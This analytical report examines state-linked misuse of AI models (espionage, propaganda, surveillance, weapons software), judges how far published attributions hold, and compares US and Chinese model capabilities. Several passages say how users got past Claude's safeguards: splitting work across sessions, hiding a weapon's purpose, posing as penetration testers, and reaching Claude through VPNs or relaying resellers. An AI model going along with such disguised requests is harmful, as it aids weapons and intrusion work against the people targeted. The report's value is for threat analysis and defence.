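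The reports covered wages, hiring and firing at a supposed research organisation called the Social Research Center, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI concluded from this that the Russians were probably running the center through an invented leader named Mia Clark. The center's Latin American employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and wrote most of its articles themselves.

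In its most successful campaign, the group said it had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, and a Polish news report then led a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI rated the operation five on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted.

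The group's own reports of such successes are less reliable. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, notes that some exaggerated results or took credit for events the group had nothing to do with. People writing to their bosses have a reason to overstate their results. In the Peruvian case, OpenAI found the published articles, so the claim of press coverage does not depend on the group's word.

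Dark Clark is fairly strongly linked to Russia, but not to a particular agency. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators wrote mainly in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. They also asked about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation, and claimed credit for some activities previously connected with it. OpenAI could not establish that Dark Clark and Politology were the same, and did not attribute the operation to any government body.

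News coverage of Dark Clark mentions no refusals, and a model would have little reason to refuse to write a progress report. Losing ChatGPT would slow the operators' reporting, but the Social Research Center's staff could continue their research without it.

Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians were using AI as a shortcut, as many people do at work. He thought an Iranian group in the same disclosure got more from it. The group invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets, in language good enough for editors to accept. OpenAI said the group resembled a business running campaigns for hire, but could not identify the people behind it or their client.

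Other propaganda offices gave Claude similar work. One of the three Iranian institutions that reached it through VPNs used it to produce ministerial planning documents, including complete arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. An employee of a Russian state broadcaster had it write captions and voiceover scripts. In a case that Anthropic links with high confidence to United Arab Emirates officials, the user used it to ghostwrite testimony for the UN Human Rights Council that was supposed to come from independent Sudanese witnesses.

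### Weapons engineers and their suppliers

Weapons programmes need documents as well as designs. One Chinese user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and had Claude criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer would. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a defence manufacturer that hoped to supply the Chinese navy, but could not identify the company.

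A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find Chinese and Hong Kong intermediaries for European goods that trade controls kept out of Russia. The manager's emails to suppliers hid who the goods were for. Anthropic says such cases are particularly hard to detect, because a request for a price quote or a list of suppliers looks like any other business correspondence.

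A group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write the programs that steer and steady a weapon in flight. The group already had the hardware and knew how to use it. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range above 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The engineers ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the results.

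The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the engineers returned to Claude to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever put a working weapon into service.

Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests. The engineers got others through by concealing the purpose of the software and splitting the work across separate sessions. After the ban, they still had a simulation toolkit that ran offline.

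Anthropic does not name a sponsor for the group. The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen, so anyone running three missile programmes there would very likely need its approval. This is an inference from geography, and it does not show who paid the engineers or gave them orders.

The Chinese weapons researcher's ties to a state are better documented. Account data and content flagged by Anthropic's safeguards link the researcher to the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Over twelve versions, the researcher used Claude to build a suite of about 16 programs for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The software assessed an opponent's radars and missile sites and ranked them by attack priority. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker.

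Anthropic does not describe any refusals in this case. After the ban, the researcher's self-hosted model could still operate the software, even if it was less useful for further development. As in Mali, the user got a commercial model to help build something that a local model could then use.

The Russian drone team was less closely tied to the state. Its members wanted a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They trained an image-recognition program on footage from the war in Ukraine and used a location in Donetsk for demonstrations. They tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

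Anthropic thinks the freelancers had ties to a regional university. If their claim of military funding is false, they may have been hoping to interest the army in the project. Anthropic reports no refusals in this case either. Claude Code had saved its work in the team's project files, so the ban would not have deleted it.

Anthropic writes that in its weapons cases, banning every account it could link to an actor shut down the whole operation. That can only be true of the part that ran through Claude. The Yemeni engineers had their offline toolkit, the Chinese researcher had another model, and the Russian team had its code. The bans may still have delayed them considerably, especially the Yemeni group, which had relied on Claude to do its software engineers' work.

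### The cases by task and type of actor

State employees, contractors and freelancers all appear in these cases, often doing the same kinds of work.

| Task | State body or its staff | Contractor, supplier or freelancer | Employer unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and dossiers | Chinese cyber police unit and state security bureau; religious-affairs desk (probable) | Chinese public-opinion monitor (medium confidence) | Dark Clark, run from Russia |
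| Propaganda and media work | Politology's coordinator in Bangui; Iranian propaganda institutions; Russian state broadcaster's employee | Iranian group with invented journalists (probably for hire, client unknown) | |
| Recruiting informants | | User targeting Uyghurs in Syria (low confidence) | |
| Surveillance software | Two Iranian units (high confidence) | Consultant in Mali (probable) | |
| Weapons proposals and procurement | | Moscow procurement manager; author of the anti-torpedo proposal (probable) | |
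| Weapons software | Chinese air-defence researcher | Russian drone team (state funding unverified) | Rocket engineers in northern Yemen |

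## How much the published cases prove

In most of these cases, the only evidence of who the user worked for is a judgement by Anthropic or OpenAI. To learn how states behave from these cases, a reader also has to infer that a state was behind the user, that the user chose the model, and that the published cases resemble the unpublished ones. Each inference could be wrong independently of the others.

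### How a provider works out who is behind an account

Attribution means connecting activity to the person or organisation responsible for it. A provider starts with accounts, often in false names, and looks for clues of several kinds:

- Infrastructure: the servers, proxies and internet addresses a user works through. A match with servers that a known group has used before is good evidence. A shared commercial service is much weaker evidence, because its other customers use the same addresses.
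- Working hours: when the user is active, which suggests a time zone and sometimes an office job.
- Targets: whose interests the choice of victims would serve.
- Language: what the user writes in, including comments in code. This narrows down who the user might be, but rarely identifies an employer.
- Self-disclosure: what users say about themselves, on purpose or by accident.

What users say about themselves is most convincing when they had a reason to keep it quiet. The Iranian propagandists hid their location but then named their institutions, which gained them nothing. Anthropic also found the institutions' branding in the footers of their documents. A claim is much weaker evidence when it helps the user get an answer. The user who wrote the Chinese anti-torpedo proposal claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector, but Anthropic did not believe this.

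The content of the work can also suggest state involvement. The contractor who scored foreign news for political sensitivity produced documents recommending enforcement actions that only a government could carry out. Those documents are good evidence that the customer was a government, but they don't show that a government employee typed the prompts.

Some attributions depend on earlier ones. GTG-20006 is linked to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russian foreign intelligence, as Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes. If either link is wrong, the conclusion about Russian intelligence fails, even if Anthropic has described the hacking accurately.

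### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's attribution of the GTG-1002 hacking campaign to the Chinese state drew the most criticism. The company's November 2025 report calls the group state-sponsored without giving the evidence, and names none of the roughly thirty targets.

Critics mainly objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as the attackers' internet addresses or the fingerprints of their files. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that other organisations can search their own systems for these traces to find out whether the same attackers reached them. He contrasts Anthropic's report with one by the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, who published detailed indicators for a Chinese espionage campaign. A security specialist known as djnn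 complained that little in Anthropic's report could be verified, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic did not answer requests for technical information from the news site BleepingComputer, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic replied to the criticism by saying the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That may have protected some potential victims, but it gave the public no way to check the attribution. Public indicators would have let independent researchers compare the attackers' servers with those of known Chinese groups. Only Anthropic's logs could show how much of the work Claude did, which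 was one of the questions raised by Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency.

Klein also gave reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

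The hours and the holiday suggest people with office jobs in China, but a private contractor's staff would keep the same hours. The targets suggest espionage, though a contractor might choose them hoping to sell what it stole. The overlap with earlier state hackers could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published it. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, lists GTG-1002 more cautiously as a "likely China nexus" espionage actor. Its entry follows Anthropic's account closely, so it's hardly independent confirmation.

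The other main objection is that Chinese state hackers would have used a Chinese model. The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why China's hackers have to use Anthropic if China is doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in the hackers' position she would have built something in-house, because a large American provider was likely to detect them.

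Saade accepted that the hackers were Chinese and inferred that they wanted Washington to see what they could do. *China's AI Revolution* started from much the same assumption but doubted that the group was Chinese. An assumption that can lead to either conclusion can't do much to settle who the hackers were.

Rejecting the attribution on the grounds that Chinese state hackers would not use American models comes close to begging the question, because the case is supposed to help establish whether they do. Someone who rules this out in advance will dismiss every case that shows it.

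A weaker version of the objection is reasonable. Capable hackers have a reason to avoid a service that can watch them, so a claim that they used one needs better evidence. But each well-supported case makes the next less surprising, and GTG-1002 is one of several. OpenAI and Microsoft named two Chinese state-linked groups among OpenAI's users in 2024, and Google later caught China's APT27 using Gemini.

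Some evidence also counts against Saade's theory that the group wanted attention. The operators disguised their requests as legitimate security tests, and Anthropic thinks this kept them hidden long enough to launch the campaign. Hackers who wanted Anthropic to notice them had little reason to do that, unless they wanted to finish the job first. GTG-1002 was most likely a Chinese espionage group that hoped to avoid detection. It plausibly worked for the state, but the public can't verify Anthropic's claim that it did.

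### Requests that the user may never have meant for Claude

Even a correct attribution doesn't show that the user chose the model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed some of their customers' requests to Claude, both to answer them and to collect training data.

One of those customers was the probable Chinese army user who wanted to know whether a person was behaving abnormally. The user uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside army facilities and institutes of a state-owned defence electronics group. The user sent the request to Kimi, and Moonshot passed it on through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic doesn't explain why it links the user to the army. The footage from outside army buildings is consistent with an army user, but the police might have it too.

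The IT operator handling Russian defence data had turned to DeepSeek. The operator's requests gave an American company working credentials for a Russian government database.

If this is right, both users had chosen Chinese models, and they are better evidence of a preference for Chinese models than for American ones. Someone counting military users in Claude's logs could easily miss this and record them as a Chinese soldier and a Russian official who preferred an American model.

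Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the relaying. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours. The US government has made related accusations, but they don't confirm the relaying. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions an American intelligence advisory that named six Chinese firms. The accusation and the advisory both concern distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Moonshot could have done that without showing customers Claude's answers. China's commerce ministry has rejected the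 American distillation claims as baseless.

It is unclear how often relaying happens. Without Moonshot's total traffic, nobody outside the company can tell whether the requests Anthropic counted were a large or tiny share of Kimi's use.

The doubt is weaker in some cases than in others. GTG-1002 built its framework around Claude Code and had to talk Claude into helping. The Moscow procurement manager used a VPN to get around Anthropic's regional block, and the Chinese air-defence researcher used Claude's chat, coding and office-work tools. All three clearly knew whose product they were using. It's harder to tell whether customers of a reseller or a research platform knew.

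### Why ten cases could mean fifty users or five thousand

A few well-attributed cases are enough to show that state actors sometimes use American models. Showing that they usually do, or that they prefer them, requires knowing how many state actors use AI and which models they choose. The published cases can't provide this, because a case appears only if someone uses a provider's service and the provider both detects them and chooses to publish the case.

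Suppose that 10,000 people who work for a state use AI in their jobs. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Use is rare | Use is common |
|---|---|---|
| State workers who use AI | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Of these, users of one American service | 50 | 5,000 |
| Users the provider detects | 20 (40% of 50) | 200 (4% of 5,000) |
| Cases it publishes | 10 (half of 20) | 10 (5% of 200) |
| Share of state workers using the service | 0.5% | 50% |

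A reader who sees ten published cases can't tell which column is true, although use is a hundred times as common in the second. A rise from ten cases to twenty could mean that state use doubled or that the provider hired more investigators.

Published cases probably overrepresent careless users, because someone who tells a chatbot which ministry they work for is easier to identify than someone who asks short, harmless-looking questions through a reseller. An explanation of state use based on these cases will tend to make state actors look careless. The cases also skew towards large, dramatic operations. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as "the most notable and novel" activity it has found, and says they are not typical misuse. Use of a model on a state's own machines doesn't appear in these records, so they can't show how often state actors choose an American model over their own.

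Anthropic's thirty-day search of activity associated with adversarial state institutions found mostly civilian science, and it is less biased toward dramatic cases. But Anthropic could search only the activity it had linked to those institutions, and the search was about scientific research, so it provides little evidence about hackers or police.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has published one much larger dataset. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches the activity to MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques and records 13,873 observations of them.

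Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one system to another inside a network after breaking in. GTG-1002 did this, which made it unusual even among the hackers Anthropic banned.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depended on the user's intent, skill and evasion, up to 35 on what the model could contribute, and up to 30 on actual or possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. Claude also did some of the scoring, grading users' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools.

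Guru and colleagues don't break down the accounts by country or say how many belonged to state actors, which is the information that matters most for explaining state use. They treat each account as a separate actor, but the two Iranian surveillance units had 16 accounts between them. Anthropic's summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), says the 832 accounts are a subset of those the company banned, chosen because there was enough detail to assess their techniques. That probably favours users who did a lot of work on Claude over those who asked a few questions and left. The 6.5% figure is therefore a share of well-documented, banned accounts, and the share among all hackers who use Claude may be quite different.

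### Who gains from these conclusions

Anthropic has several interests in how people read its cases. A story about elite spies relying on Claude advertises Claude's abilities, and evidence that its competitors Moonshot and DeepSeek depend on Claude makes them look weaker. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released open-weight models. Security companies also sell more protection when attackers seem formidable.

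These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make them false. Anthropic admits that Claude helped Chinese security officials across many sessions without objecting, and that the operator of the virology platform returned within days of a ban. A company inventing material to promote itself would be unlikely to include such embarrassing details. Conclusions such as how much work Claude saved or how far a rival relies on it deserve more suspicion, because they both flatter the company and depend on records that only it can see.

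### What people outside the companies can confirm

Evidence from outside the providers usually shows more clearly that an operation took place than what part the model played in it. Microsoft's account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks and the Politology invoices are the best examples among the state cases, and the invoices at least show payment for ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that was word for word the same as text Claude had written. The post is public, but only Anthropic can confirm that the text came from Claude.

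In another of its cases, Anthropic banned an account in June 2026 that was building a surveillance platform, apparently for Arabic-speaking customers in the Gulf. The platform was very similar to a product from the company S2T, which the journalism network Forbidden Stories had reported on in 2023 based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The brochure makes it more believable that S2T was involved, but it is no evidence that S2T used Claude.

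In October 2025, a month before the GTG-1002 disclosure, the security firm Volexity concluded with high confidence that a hacking group thought to be linked to China was using language models, according to The Stack. It based this on the speed and variety of the group's campaigns and on nonsensical decisions that a person would be unlikely to make, and it published technical indicators. Critics wanted this kind of evidence from Anthropic. But signs like these can't reliably distinguish an American model from a Chinese one, so they support the claim that China-linked hackers use AI without showing whose AI they prefer.

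## The first explanation: a capability gap

The simplest reason to use an American model is that it does the job better than anything else the user can get. A capability gap, in this sense, is the difference between what someone can get done with an American model and what the same person could get done with the best alternative, on the same task and at the same time. It has four parts:

- Model gap: the difference in ability between the best American models and the best domestic ones.
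- Tool gap: the difference between agent tools, such as Claude Code and its domestic rivals.
- Access gap: the difference between what a state owns and what one of its units can use.
- Safeguard gap: the difference between what a model can do and what its safeguards let a user extract.

Stricter safeguards usually make the American service less useful to a hacker, who may get more help from a weaker model that never refuses than from a stronger one that often does.

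### How far behind are Chinese models?

Testers usually express the model gap as a lag in months. They find an older American model that scores about the same as a new Chinese one and count the months between the two releases.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, which a developer can't easily train for.

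CAISI combines its test results using a method from exam scoring. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the difference between them determines the model's chance of success. On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten.

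The gap varied widely between tests. DeepSeek came within a few points of GPT-5.5 on mathematics contests and science questions. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, it scored 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the puzzles. On a test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked only at hacking and found a shorter lag. It puts the two best open-weight models, both Chinese, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, did best. CAISI (2026) assessed the same model separately and found a similar lag in hacking and a longer one overall.

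| Chinese model | What the tester measured | American model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
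| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

These figures measure the lag on the day a Chinese model came out. The lag then grows until the next release, so a police bureau that installed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and never replaced it would be much further behind by December.

The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. It also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A small difference in an overall score can hide a large one in a particular skill. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a difference of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, but DeepSeek's hacking results show a large gap in that skill.

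The most detailed comparison of hacking ability concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks, with partial credit for intermediate steps. K3 scored 32%, and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

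The institutes also had K3 attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The best American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. K3 is therefore three months behind if one success is enough, and much further behind otherwise. One success might be enough for a spy who can keep trying, but failed attempts on a real network may alert its defenders.

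Estimates of the gap changed from month to month in autumn 2026. In *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, 박 (2026) reports that in late October Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the best American model in the overall ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. DeepSeek came second in a cybersecurity ranking. That is hard to reconcile with CAISI's results, though CAISI had tested DeepSeek six months earlier and the two rankings may measure different skills.

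EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models by early December. New American models had come out in the meantime. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) describes new Artificial Analysis tests that suggested Chinese open-weight models were weaker than previously estimated. The American lead is real, but its size varies greatly depending on which test is used and in which week.

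### The UK test of December 2026

American models have become much better at hacking since the summer tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, called Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberate route for the attacker to find, and it follows many of the recommended defences. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments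 and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

A state hacker with an ordinary account would not get these results. AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards off, but OpenAI sells them with the safeguards on. The network also had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The test is therefore better evidence of the models' capabilities than of how much customers can use them.

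AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so there is no Chinese score to compare. Kimi K3's single success against the much easier network suggests that it would do badly on Zero Energy. American models also improved quickly on CyScenarioBench, a set of long simulated attacks used by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 59%. Kimi K3 had begun to solve some of the attacks by the summer, which Irregular took as a sign that the gap might be shrinking.

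A lag of a few months can matter more than it used to. When one generation of models never gets into a well-defended network and the next always does, a hacker who is one generation behind is at a large disadvantage.

### What one unit can use

The national lag doesn't measure how far behind any particular office is. TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks Chinese hackers, believes Kimi K3 is too expensive for the hackers to run themselves. If so, they are using a weaker model even though China has K3, and the gap they face is the one between DeepSeek and Claude. They could use K3 through Moonshot's own service, as the probable army user in Chengdu did, but then Moonshot would handle their data.

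The published scores also leave out the tool gap. CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent software, which is the fair way to compare models but removes any advantage Claude gets from working inside Claude Code. One case suggests this advantage matters to hackers. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) describes an open folder of 2,431 files that researchers at the security company Hunt.io found in June 2026 on a server used in an intrusion campaign. The files included attack scripts, stolen source code and notes in Chinese.

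According to the security company Deepwatch, suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers attacked government systems and other targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, using DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to run commands. They apparently valued Anthropic's tool but thought a Chinese model was good enough to direct it. Anthropic says DeepSeek sometimes relayed requests from users like these to Claude, though there's no sign that it relayed theirs.

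Weaker safeguards can make up for a large gap in ability. On CAISI's hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek solved 32%. If GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked requests at random and DeepSeek answered everything, a hacker would solve more puzzles with DeepSeek whenever GPT-5.5 answered less than about 45% of requests, because 45% of 71% is about 32%.

In practice, refusals aren't random, since the most useful requests are often the most suspicious. By this simple calculation, Claude would not be worth using at the Iranian malware developer's rate of nine refusals in ten, and splitting up the work to lower that rate took effort. Chinese models require much less effort. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers just asked again, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the attacks in its evaluation.

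The calculation is different for the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 produced no complete attack from the 41 browser flaws, so an American model would be better even if it answered only one request in ten. A hacker could sensibly use DeepSeek for most of an operation and put up with Claude's refusals for the few steps DeepSeek can't do.

### Signs that users want the better model

Even people who report that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek think the hackers would like a better model. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, calls Western models "highly sought-after", according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The grey market for Claude in China also suggests demand for better models, since its customers risk buying from resellers when they could use DeepSeek or Kimi legally. Most of these customers are probably ordinary developers, so the market is better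 evidence that Chinese engineers rate Claude highly than that the state does.

Some hackers have turned to an American model when they got stuck. The Taiwanese security firm CyCraft found thousands of screenshots from a Chinese startup of about ten people that sold hacking tools. During an attack on a Western think tank, the hackers had obtained an employee's encrypted database from the messaging app Signal but could not read it, so they asked ChatGPT to help build software that could. The startup supplied at least four hacking groups. The activity of one overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, a group the Chinese government backs, according to the US Justice Department.

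This might not be a capability gap, though it looks like one. The screenshots show that the hackers needed help, but not whether they had tried DeepSeek. The same problem applies to GTG-10007's search for unknown flaws. American models have their largest lead in this kind of work, but nobody outside the group knows whether its members compared Claude with anything else.

Other evidence suggests that China wants American AI technology itself. According to the security company CrowdStrike, Chinese hackers are stealing AI capabilities that China "cannot build fast enough" (The Washington Times, 2026). If that's right, someone in the Chinese state thinks American companies are ahead. But stealing a company's technology is a way to stop depending on that company, while renting its model through a false account continues the dependence.

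This explanation seems easier to apply to Russia and Iran. Russia has its own language models, such as Sber's GigaChat, but neither country has one that competes with the best American or Chinese models. A Russian spy who wants a strong model has to use a foreign one.

Russians and Iranians can download Chinese models such as DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 as easily as anyone, and at least one IT operator who handled Russian defence data chose DeepSeek. A Russian hacking group with suitable hardware therefore faces roughly the same gap as a Chinese one between the models it can run itself and American frontier models. Russia's lack of a good domestic model explains why Russian spies use foreign AI, but only the difference between Claude and DeepSeek can explain why GTG-20006 used Claude.

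### TeamT5's evidence against the explanation

The strongest evidence that state hackers don't need the best model comes from TeamT5, which published its findings in August 2026. It obtained scripts and logs showing that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government used AI throughout their operations. Unlike the American providers, TeamT5 can also find hackers who use Chinese models.

The company found that these hackers generally favour DeepSeek. Li says this is because it is fairly powerful and has very weak guardrails against hacking. DeepSeek is also easy to customise and cheap to run. By AISI's figures, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

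A group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write code that exploits security flaws. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, so its findings may overstate how much hackers prefer models that leave recognisable traces.

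TeamT5 had recorded no attack that used Kimi K3, even though K3 is the stronger model. So far, this is only weak evidence that hackers don't always want the most capable tool. Moonshot released K3 only in mid-July and planned to publish its weights by the end of that month. Hackers had a few weeks to adopt it before TeamT5 reported, and TeamT5 would also have had to detect their attacks in that time. The evidence would be stronger if TeamT5 continued to find no attacks that used K3.

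The most striking claim is that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI and using it to develop malware. NDTV's account doesn't give the months TeamT5 compared or the number of attacks in either period, so the rise could have been from 10 attacks to 21 or from 1,000 to 2,100.

The rise might also have happened because the groups hired more people or received more orders, or because TeamT5 became better at finding their attacks. If AI did cause most of it, DeepSeek and other open-source models were enough to make experienced hackers far more productive. Those hackers would then have little reason to risk using an American account for the same routine work.

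TeamT5 also found an exception. A group called Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company, set up its own copy of Kali, a standard collection of security-testing programs, and had Claude Code use it to move from one system to another. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as an engineer running a security test. GTG-1002 had used much the same story a year earlier.

Slime22's use of Claude supports the capability explanation, although one group's choice can't show that capability was the reason. The group used Claude to move through networks, where a Chinese model would have been least adequate. That work takes many steps, and the model has to keep track of what it has found and recover from mistakes. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker at attacks on simulated networks than at short tasks. It didn't get as far through The Last Ones, one of those simulated networks,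 as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best American models for hacking even when Anthropic released it seven months earlier.

### What should happen if the gap closes or widens

If capability drives the choice, state users are likely to use American models mainly for work that Chinese models do badly, such as long intrusions and difficult exploits. As Chinese models catch up on a task, users will probably move it to a model they control. If the American lead grows, more of them should be willing to tolerate refusals and bans, at least for their hardest work.

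If hackers used Claude because Chinese models were weaker, they should switch as those models catch up, and their behaviour fits this fairly well. GTG-1002 used Claude Code in September 2025. By June 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 could match Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 two months after it detected GTG-1002, so by June a group that wanted to repeat the campaign could plausibly have done so with a Chinese model. In 2026, TeamT5 and Hunt.io both found Chinese hackers relying on DeepSeek. These hackers may not be the people behind GTG-1002 and may have different habits, so the findings don't prove that anyone switched.

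The lag matters less once a model is good enough for the job. An attacker who needs to sort stolen email gains little from a model that is eight months newer. But how good a model must be for hacking depends on the defenders. If they use the newest American models to find and fix flaws, a hacker with an older model will find fewer left to exploit, even if that model is better than the one the hacker had last year. In that case, a constant lag could still push hackers back towards American services.

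It is too early to see whether the Astra models have had this effect. OpenAI had been selling GPT-6.2 Astra for only two weeks when AISI published its test. The lead may grow further. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A rise in the providers' published cases wouldn't be conclusive. It would be stronger evidence if investigators who work from hacked networks, as TeamT5 does, saw groups abandon DeepSeek for American models despite the refusals.

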